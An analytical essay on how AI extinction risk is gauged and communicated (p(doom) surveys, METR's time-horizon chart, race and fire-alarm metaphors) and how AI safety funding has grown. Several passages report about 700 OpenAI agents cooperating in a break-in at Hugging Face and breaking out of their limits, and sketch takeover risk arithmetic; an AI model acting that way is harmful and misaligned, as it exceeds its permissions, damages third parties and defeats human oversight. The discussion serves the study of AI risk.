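Critics suspect that worried people are more likely to take part in the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the 2023 round alongside effective altruism's growing focus on AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the suspicion well. The 2023 invitations described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. The median answer among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human AI was also 5%.

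This makes it unlikely that a few campaigners produced the result, but it also casts doubt on the respondents' expertise. If people who have barely thought about a question give the same answer as people who have studied it, they may be relying more on what sounds reasonable than on any analysis. AI Impacts says the figures are rough estimates, useful mainly for disproving the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10% to the AI Impacts question. The models learned from text that includes many published estimates, so their agreement with the researchers adds little evidence.

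A self-selected audience can give very different numbers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a talk at Harvard answered a nearly identical question before it began, and their mean answer was 50.5%. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space, but the answers probably differed mainly because people worried about AI are more likely to attend a talk about it. The campaign group Palisade Research had a similar problem with its video interviews of current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found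 interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented.

### METR's chart of task lengths

METR's chart of how long a task AI models can complete is probably the most closely defined indicator of urgency. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt them. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

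chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If b is 1, for example, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works, and succeeding half the time is well short of being reliable.

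*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth, which hardly affects so steep a trend. The limited length of the test tasks is a more serious problem for the newest measurements. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the results don't show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

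Even a perfect version of METR's chart would measure only capability. Danger also depends on what a model is trying to achieve, what systems it can reach, how closely people watch it and how many copies are running. If an attack needs ten steps and an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing each, one agent succeeds about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰), but the chance that at least one of 700 independent agents succeeds is about 50%. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's chart is good evidence of when AGI will arrive, but much weaker evidence of how likely it is to go badly.

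### Four tests

A good indicator of urgency would pass four tests, and none of these indicators passes them all. It would measure a defined quantity, so that people could agree on what a reading means. Someone else could repeat the method and get a similar answer. The indicator would fall if the world became safer, and some readings would change somebody's decision.

| Indicator | Defined quantity | Repeatable method | Ability to fall | Link to a decision |
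|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Clock | No | No, the board uses its judgement | Yes, and it has | None at any particular setting |
| IMD's AI Safety Clock | No | Not by outsiders | In principle | None at any particular setting |
| One person's p(doom) | Only with an outcome, date and assumptions | No | Yes | Only if the person has one in mind |
| AI Impacts surveys | Yes, though two of the three versions have no date | Yes | Yes | None built in |
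| 2022 tournament | Yes | Yes | Yes | None built in |
| METR's chart | Yes, up to about 16 hours | Yes | Hardly | None built in |

An indicator of urgency needs to be able to fall, because people learn nothing from one that would rise whatever happened. The Doomsday Clock meets this test, since its board moved it back to 17 minutes to midnight as the Cold War was ending. METR's chart, which METR made to measure capability, does badly as an indicator of danger. It records the best result so far, so it can fall only if METR corrects an error, and better safeguards wouldn't lower it.

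Nearly all of these indicators are weakest in their link to decisions. The *Bulletin* recommends actions each year, such as talks between the United States and Russia about their arsenals, but no government has promised to do anything when the Clock reaches 80 seconds. Survey results are also weakly tied to decisions unless someone decides in advance what level of risk is too high. Respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey gave a median estimate of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, yet 34% of them were most optimistic about faster global development of AI over the next five years, and another 34% about slower development.

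In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, a majority of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of continuing to pursue global AI leadership. An official can act on this kind of comparison, although people may disagree about how much risk is tolerable. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, supported the survey.

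Unlike a clock reading, a probability can also be used in calculations that guide decisions. Charles Jones, for example, used the probability that AI kills everyone to calculate what share of GDP to spend on safety. But his answer is a total budget, which someone would still have to divide between projects.

### Why a high p(doom) doesn't pick a project

Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of existential catastrophe at 20%. Ana attributes 18 percentage points of that to an AI takeover and 2 to an engineered pandemic, while Ben does the reverse. They can each fund one of two projects that cost the same. One would remove 1% of the takeover risk and the other 1% of the pandemic risk. By Ana's figures, the takeover project would cut the total risk by 0.18 percentage points and the pandemic project by 0.02. Ben gets the opposite result, so they should fund different projects despite having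 the same p(doom).

Clara thinks the total risk is only 4%, with 3.6 percentage points from a takeover and 0.4 from a pandemic. She should make the same choice as Ana, because by her estimates too, the takeover project does nine times as much good.

Knowing where the risk comes from isn't enough to choose a project, because projects rarely remove equal shares of the risk they target. If companies would mostly ignore the takeover project's results, it might remove only 0.1% of the takeover risk. If the pandemic project would remove 2% of the pandemic risk, then by Ana's figures the takeover project would cut the total risk by 0.018 percentage points and the pandemic project by 0.04. She should fund the pandemic project, even though she still considers a takeover nine times as likely.

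The total does matter when people compare AI safety work with other causes. A project that removes a given share of the takeover risk is worth five times as much by Ana's figures as by Clara's, so Clara might reasonably buy mosquito nets while Ana funds safety work.

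## Do emergency language and metaphors change what people believe and support?

The words people use for AI often imply what to do about it, while a p(doom) of 20% does not. If AI development is described as a race, the natural response is to speed up. If advanced AI is compared to a pandemic, it follows that governments should watch for early cases and build up supplies.

*AI is Like…*, an Institute for Law & AI review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 comparisons for AI and explains how they can influence research, lawmaking and court cases. For example, people who sued the makers of image generators described the software as a collage tool, which implies that it copies existing pictures. Others compared it to an inspector who only measures pictures, which implies that it may not break copyright law.

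Each of the metaphors common in arguments about AI risk suggests a policy and leaves something out:

| Metaphor | What it suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Go faster than the rival | The winner may not be safe |
| Manhattan Project | Put the work in a secret programme run by the state | Secrecy keeps out people who might find mistakes |
| Pandemic | Prepare for something that is coming anyway | Companies build AI on purpose and could stop |
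| Closing window | Act before the evidence is complete | Some hasty choices are hard to reverse |
| Fire alarm | Wait for the signal, then leave together | People may not agree on the signal or the exit |

The same comparison can also support opposite policies. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts. Others who compare AI to nuclear technology want an international body modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites.

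The closing window is the hardest of these metaphors to judge because it is sometimes accurate. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million, uses the phrase as a heading in its case for helping countries such as Canada and Japan to influence AI. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of choosing a good AI law now, and another year of evidence would raise that to 80%. If there is a 30% chance that it will be too late to act by then, waiting gives a 56% chance of success (0.7 × 0.8), so it is better to wait. If the chance of being too late is 40%, waiting gives a 48% chance, so it is better to act now. Someone who says the window is closing therefore needs to say how fast. A foundation can act on weaker evidence than a legislature can, because grants are easier to end than laws.

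### The race with China

American politicians of both parties talk about AI as a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the same hearing that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

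Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have used the story of an AI race with China. Its author based it largely on a paper she wrote with the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. In 2017, Altman warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, California considered a bill that would have required safety tests before powerful models were released. Opponents warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

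Describing AI development as a race makes slowing down hard to defend, but people who accept the metaphor still disagree about how to win. The Biden administration tried to keep the US ahead by denying China advanced chips, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for tighter export controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each side uses the metaphor to support the policy it already prefers.

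Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading existing uses of AI through the economy. According to a critique quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

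This is a good reason to doubt that the Chinese government is racing to AGI. But published plans don't reveal everything a government is doing, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself had earlier written with Cave, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), that the race rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's ambitious national goals.

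Describing AI development as a race could also help make it one. At a conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant said that the first line of the US government's AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one person's account, but it describes the effect that critics of the metaphor fear.

People worried about AI risk helped spread the story too. According to Transformer, two research organisations funded by Coefficient Giving appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China and AGI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake.

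Unlike a runner who wins a race, a country that builds AGI first may still be in danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country racing to AGI could lose to its rival, set off a war, or win and then lose control of what it had built. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the assumptions used to justify racing also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. For example, if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a country that is falling behind has a reason to attack before its rival builds it.

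### What happens when people read a warning

Metaphors can change what people recommend, but the effect may be modest. Maas cites a 2011 study in which some people read a description of crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The virus group put more emphasis on public-health measures, but most people in both groups still preferred law and order.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested writing about AI on 815 Americans. Participants answered surveys before and after reading excerpts from three articles. One group of 97 read a packet about catastrophic risks, which the researchers called "Doomsday". One passage said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons and that the clock was "ticking".

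After reading it, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors were about 147,000 and 37, meaning the data were that many times more likely if people's views had changed than if they hadn't. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change, but a rough calculation assuming a typical prior suggests average shifts of about 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations of the individual changes, which are fairly large for one reading session.

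The result on safety testing is less secure because participants answered different questions about testing before and after they read the articles, so some of the change could come from the difference in questions. The evidence was inconclusive on whether people became more worried about humans losing control of AI, the risk many safety campaigners most want to convey.

The other 718 participants read neutral articles. Some versions described AI systems as if they were people, with phrases such as "how they think", and others avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference to people's views. A text's content seemed to matter more than its style, but Hou and colleagues didn't test emergency language separately. That would have required comparing the Doomsday articles with calmer versions that contained the same facts.

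In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk also changed opinions slightly. Neither team measured whether people later gave money, contacted a politician or voted differently.

Climate researchers have tested emergency wording more directly. In *Upping the ante?*, Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart (2021) showed Americans news posts that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The term used had no clear effect on support for climate policies, and "emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible than "climate change" did.

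Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 approaches on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy text did more than any other approach to make people willing to share climate information on social media, but it made them do less of a tedious task that funded real tree planting. These results may not apply to AI. Climate change is familiar and many people have firm opinions about it, so warnings about AI might change more minds.

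### From "global priority" to "pace the frontier"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but the leading companies carried on. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

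The second statement, a single sentence from 2023, was easier to sign because it called for no specific action. People who wanted to ban superintelligence could sign it, and so could people who wanted to build it first. Maas notes that a vague term can help people work together when they disagree about the details. The statement helped make worrying about extinction respectable, but it contained no specific commitment that signatories could be held to.

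Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was more specific. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI (September 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and that Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. "Pace" is also an easier word for companies to accept than "pause", because it implies that development continues.

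President Trump replied with the race metaphor: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote him from a news report published two days after the essay.

The agreement of four company heads shows a change in attention. That change leads to action when evaluators can get information and act on it. An evaluator with full access who can't publish a finding or delay a release may not change what the company does.

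Astral Codex Ten lists other activity from the same weeks. Pamela Mishkin organised a coalition of AI company staff, some of whom want to hold their bosses to the new commitments. Coefficient Giving offered founders of new safety organisations up to $20 million each to build at scale. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was starting an institute that aimed to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January. These are actions, or at least serious plans, but the essay may not have caused them. Coefficient Giving probably began preparing its programme before Amodei published it.

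### Waiting for a fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that people who wait for a clear sign that AGI is near will wait too long. He began with a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who ignored the smoke.

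The researchers also put real students in groups of three, and five of the eight groups did nothing. If three people each had an independent 75% chance of reacting, at least one would react about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Yudkowsky's explanation is that each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, so everyone sees calm people.

A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Yudkowsky thought that no event before AGI would serve as such an alarm, because people could always argue about what the event meant. Even insiders can fail to see a breakthrough coming. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.

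Part of the argument has held up well. Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived and many others expect it within a decade. Even after the Hugging Face break-in, people can disagree about how likely an AI takeover is.

The events of 2026 count against Yudkowsky's claim about embarrassment. Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have now raised the possibility of extinction, so a member of Congress who asks about it is not alone. Yudkowsky allowed that people might feel able to say AGI was ten years away "very soon before the end", so he could take this openness as a sign that little time is left. But if both silence and open concern fit his argument, neither is good evidence for it.

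The metaphor also assumes that people know what to do when the alarm rings. One reader of the essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. They also know where the exit is. People disagree about what to do about AI, with some wanting a pause and others wanting to build AGI before China does. A company that stops may also lose customers to one that carries on, even if acting on the alarm is no longer embarrassing.

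People can partly decide in advance when to act on AI risk. One reader suggested asking AI researchers what would count as their personal fire alarm, and another wanted to know how much warning it would give. Yudkowsky thought anyone who prefers to wait should have a schedule of what to do and when.

MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, is now trying to remove the fear of acting alone by asking people to pledge to join a march on Washington that will take place only if 100,000 sign up. If the pledge works, each marcher will know that the others are coming, even if no one has learned anything new about AI.

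### Should people sound the alarm?

The case for using alarming language is strongest when people already have reasons to worry but think they are alone in worrying. Public warnings can then make it feel acceptable to act, just as people in a smoky room find it easier to leave once someone else stands up. Maas reports that vivid descriptions of the injuries caused by blinding lasers and landmines also seem to have helped campaigns to ban them, though similar appeals did less for the campaign against "killer robots". AI safety campaigners may face the same difficulty, because they cannot show legislators any victims of extinction from AI.

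Repeated warnings might also wear people out. None of the AI experiments can test this, because each measured reactions to one short session. Fatigue is a reasonable worry, but there will be little evidence for it until a study follows the same people for months.

The damage to credibility is easier to analyse. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that projections of imminent AGI have been influential but badly wrong. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the predictions of people who warn of AI doom "nearly without exception, wrong". Mock overstates this, since people who warned that AI agents would break out of their limits were right about OpenAI's agents. Still, when a predicted date passes without AGI arriving, the error is hard to explain away.

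Suppose one person says there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe each year, and another says a catastrophe is certain within five years. If five years pass without one, the second person was wrong. But this is only weak evidence against the first person's warning, which implied a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of five years without a catastrophe. Listeners who remember only that both people said "soon" will stop trusting both.

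In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues made a similar case against slogans such as "12 years to save the planet". When a deadline passes without an obvious disaster, people may become cynical or decide that it is too late to act. Before it passes, people can use the sense of emergency to justify risky measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

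The argument against climate deadlines only partly applies to AI. Climate damage grows with each fraction of a degree, so a single deadline misrepresents it. An AI takeover might have a point of no return, so a deadline would describe it more accurately. But nobody knows when that point would come, so any specific year given as the deadline is more likely to be wrong.

The risk of rushed choices is the most serious objection to emergency language, because people who want to speed up AI development use it too. Aschenbrenner combined a warning about the survival of the free world with a call to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy to beat China. A frightened official is likely to choose from the plans already available, so campaigners who want safety measures chosen need to have a specific proposal ready before they raise the alarm.

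## Has the money followed the arguments?

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, estimates what 13 funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Manifund is one of the 13 and runs a website where donors can support projects directly. Many of the figures are guesses based on public documents, and the totals in the last row simply add the figures up.

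| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
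| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | About 570 | About 1,850 |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 total and should supply about 54% in 2026. The size of that fall depends on uncertain figures for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. The foundation had published no list of its AI grants by November, and Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. If the foundation gave nothing this year and Longview only matched its 2025 giving, the 2026 total would be about $1.5 billion and Coefficient Giving's share would be 68%. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, so the field depends on the couple slightly more than the table shows.

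### What the totals leave out

Coefficient Giving's own figures, from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), are $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and over $1 billion for 2026. They cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (such as training and recruiting people), with no mention of policy. Manifund got its higher figure for 2025 by adding up two of the funder's public grant lists, one of which is for global catastrophic risks in general.

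These are also commitments, which grantees may take years to spend. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three. Some money appears in the table twice, because one funder gives to another, which then makes its own grants.

No comparable total seems to exist for governments. The British government's AI Security Institute announced a £27 million fund in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, but companies and philanthropists supplied part of it. OpenAI alone gave $7.5 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Adding the whole fund to the table would count some philanthropic money twice.

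The leading AI companies don't seem to publish what they spend on safety either. Glass.ai's count of 373 safety staff at four companies allows a rough estimate. If each cost $1 million a year, an invented figure, together they would cost about $370 million, not including computing power. Philanthropists will probably commit between $1.5 billion and $1.9 billion to AI safety in 2026, but a total that included governments and companies would be mostly guesswork.

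Dividing the money by type of work is harder still. Coefficient Giving doesn't split its billion between interpretability, evaluation and the rest. It does describe four recent grants, which add up to about $308 million:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that does alignment research
- more than $70 million for Redwood Research
- $68 million for Epoch AI
- $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians

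All four support research or information about AI, but Coefficient Giving chose them as examples for a post that had already excluded policy from its totals. They therefore can't show whether funders agree with CeSIA's head that the bottleneck is political will rather than research.

### How grantmakers choose

Coefficient Giving's staff usually find grants through their own research instead of waiting for applications. One staff member investigates and recommends a project, and a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. The decision on Tsimerman's institute came 12 days after the first conversation. Most of the AI teams specialise in a theme and hedge across different timelines for transformative AI, while a separate team plans for it to arrive within a few years.

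Manifund counts 43 people on the AI teams who work on grants, so they handle an average of about $23 million a year each. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more. Requiring only two people to agree on a grant saves some of that time, and those two probably know the subject best. But if they share a mistaken assumption, the money can go out without anyone else catching it.

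The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on part-time recommenders, and had twelve in 2025. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes the marginal utility functions they use. In a simple version, the recommender gives the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. Software then spends the recommender's share in small steps, each time choosing the application where the next dollar would do the most good.

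Suppose a recommender called Dina has $320,000 to divide between a testing lab and a legal clinic. She thinks the first dollar is worth 10 at the lab and 6 at the clinic. The value falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $200,000 for the lab and $600,000 for the clinic. If the lab has received x thousand dollars and the clinic y thousand, the next dollar is worth

lab: 10 − x/20

clinic: 6 − y/100

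The first $80,000 goes to the lab, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6. The software then divides the rest so that the next dollar is worth the same at the lab and the clinic. Dina's money runs out when both values have fallen to 4, with $120,000 at the lab and $200,000 at the clinic.

Suppose the lab convinces Dina that it could use up to $500,000. She still thinks its first dollar is worth 10, but the value of each further dollar now falls more slowly, as 10 − x/50. The lab gets $240,000 and the clinic gets $80,000. Applicants therefore have a reason to describe ambitious ways to spend more, even if they would be happy with a small grant.

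A second recommender, Eli, has $240,000. He agrees with Dina about the clinic but thinks the lab is worthless, so all his money goes to the clinic. By Dina's original curves, that makes the clinic's next dollar less valuable, and the software moves some of her money to the lab:

| Case | Lab | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Dina alone | $120,000 | $200,000 |
| Dina alone, after the lab says it could use $500,000 | $240,000 | $80,000 |
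| Dina and Eli, with the lab's original limit | $160,000 | $400,000 |

The lab ends up with $40,000 more because someone who thinks it is worthless joined the panel.

A project can win funding this way with one enthusiastic supporter, which helps unusual ideas that a committee would reject. But a harmful project can also get through if a single recommender overlooks the harm. In 2026 the fund asked a panel of outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms people disputed.

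The donors keep a lot of control. They specify how much they value deferring to each recommender, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund says they could adjust the final amounts in at least one round. In October 2026 the fund withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements.

### From stated priorities to grants

A call for proposals shows what a funder wanted before it saw any applications. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) said that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and asked for technical research on AI systems that might be misaligned. Its guide covered 21 research areas, with a star for the favourites, including work on jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's safeguards), and a dagger for areas where proposals would have to meet a high standard (Open Philanthropy, 2025). Applicants were better off choosing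 a starred area if they could, so a large number of grants in those areas would be weak evidence of what researchers would otherwise have chosen.

In July 2026, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest ever for AI safety. The grant is almost as much as Coefficient Giving committed to all its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding work in 2024. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Geoffrey Irving, one of the people Palisade Research interviewed, leads Resolution.

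Resolution thinks superintelligence might arrive in the next few years, and it gives two main reasons for acting now. The first is that AI systems have recently become able to make real progress on theory, so researchers can automate part of the work. The second is that AI companies have far more money than non-profits. Resolution wants to make the race between "rigor and danger" fairer by paying well and buying a lot of computing power.

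These reasons closely match the case for speeding up protective AI if timelines are short. The grant fits the 2025 expert survey much less well, because respondents ranked deep-learning theory near the bottom and Resolution plans a lot of theoretical work alongside its experiments. But the respondents were judging a much smaller budget, before AI systems had become as useful for theory, so someone could agree with their scores and still approve a much larger grant in 2026.

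Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind that September to find founders for new safety organisations. Manifund reports that funding starts at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million for an organisation ready to grow, well above the $20 million Astral Codex Ten mentioned. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* argues that any industry whose failures can cause serious harm needs a safety ecosystem, and compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance. It also says nobody owns some of the basic problems, which is an appeal to neglectedness.

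The comparison with aviation would support work on ordinary accidents and biased decisions as well as catastrophes, but Coefficient Giving automatically filters out proposals that aren't directly related to catastrophic risks from AI. It would therefore reject a proposal to audit lending software for racial bias without comparing it with the others. The filter saves scarce staff time, and rejected applicants can apply elsewhere, but it builds the priority given to catastrophe into the process.

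Donors can also exclude an area after their own staff have decided it is worth funding. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several areas that Open Philanthropy had supported, including work on the welfare of insects and wild animals and on whether digital minds could have moral status. Moskovitz explained on the EA Forum that extra areas took up his attention and exposed him to more criticism, as well as costing money. Nobody had shown that these problems had become less important. Macroscopic still lists the welfare of AI systems among its interests, so work on digital minds hasn't lost every large funder, but few funders could replace Good Ventures.

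### Money from AI companies' shares

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public later that year, which would make many of their employees rich. Alexander Berger estimated in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that this would add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy if both listings went ahead. He used a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who thinks the listings could create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors gave away a tenth each year, that would be $37 billion.

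That money would go to every kind of cause, and Berger notes that it would be less than 10% of American giving. If, for illustration, 5% of it went to AI safety, the field would get about $1.85 billion a year, roughly doubling the 2026 total. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) also estimates how much could reach the field, allowing for how much wealth donors can turn into cash, how fast they give it away and which causes they choose. The share that goes to AI safety is especially hard to predict because there will be thousands of new donors, each with their own opinions.

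The OpenAI Foundation already owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June 2026 it was planning to commit more than $1 billion across all its programmes over the next year, and said it was finalising over $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. Manifund cites a September report by Inside Philanthropy that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million for all purposes, so its pledges still far exceed its payments.

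Funding safety work from AI shares creates a conflict of interest even for a donor who cares only about reducing risk. Suppose a foundation owns $10 billion of shares in an AI company and gives away a tenth of their value each year. A safety law that cut the company's value by a fifth would cut the foundation's annual grants from $1 billion to $800 million. Its staff would have a reason to oppose the law unless they thought it did more good than the lost $200 million of grants a year.

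*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) illustrates this point with Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help analyse the Hugging Face break-in. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. The example isn't ideal, because most of Coefficient Giving's money so far came from Facebook shares. The concern is more serious for future grants, which could leave Redwood or another investigator dependent on the value of the company it is investigating.

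Funders have tried to limit the problem in different ways. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies, and in October 2026 it said that by default it would give its stakes to the Against Malaria Foundation, which has little influence on AI policy. But the rule doesn't affect donors who keep their own shares in Anthropic. Astralis goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, which protects its independence but excludes many of the people who will soon have the most to give.

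### Can the field use the money?

Manifund's 2025 total, divided by the 1,100 people in that year's headcount, comes to about $515,000 per person. At that rate, the 2026 total would support about 3,600 people. This estimate is very rough, because the headcount includes staff whom companies pay, and many grants cover several years. The field can't train that many people in a year, but it can also spend money on computing power and higher salaries, as Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to do. Higher salaries help if they attract people from AI companies, but if they mostly move researchers between non-profits, the same work costs more.

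Peter Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, said that before the recent growth, a shortage of grantmakers had limited its technical grants, but that when staff looked for missed opportunities, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. More money alone wouldn't have solved either problem.

Small projects, by contrast, seem to be short of money. In 2026, a $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 received money. Some of the other 58 may have found it elsewhere, and the standard for endorsing a $30,000 project is much lower than the one Coefficient Giving would apply to a $30 million project. Still, the field could lack both large projects and money for small ones.

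Funders can't easily fix this by making more small grants. Manifund lets individuals with their own budgets choose projects, and it can pay within days. By November 2026 it had distributed about $7 million to 167 projects, an average of about $42,000 each. Giving away a billion dollars at that size would take about 24,000 grants. *We're building grantmaking.ai* suggests one way to reduce the work involved in small grants, which is to keep shared, up-to-date information about applicants so that each funder doesn't have to gather it separately.

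Political work may be even less ready to use the new money. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington could use it, and that most of them follow the same strategy. His main example is a draft bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have introduced national rules for the most advanced AI while overriding many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. A donor who thought the bill was a good compromise would have had few organisations to support.

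Leicht fears that new donors will either give heavily to these few groups, which could provoke a backlash, or give nothing. He admits he liked the bill, so he has a reason to want more groups that would support such deals, but his argument doesn't depend on whether the bill was good. If most groups pursue the same strategy and it fails, few will be able to try another, and giving the same groups more money wouldn't change that.

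### What made the money move?

Funders are spending more as timelines shorten, and the largest one puts catastrophic risk first, as we would expect if arguments about urgency and extinction had persuaded them. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* starts from the claim that unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly be catastrophic, and concludes that grants should focus narrowly on delaying or preventing it. But people who already believe this are more likely to become AI safety grantmakers, so the argument may have affected who makes the grants more than it changed anyone's mind.

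It is harder to say whether framing had an effect beyond that of the evidence. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking attributes their shorter timelines to AI progress, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and personal experience with AI. These reasons support shorter timelines whatever metaphor anyone uses, but people are poor judges of what influenced them.

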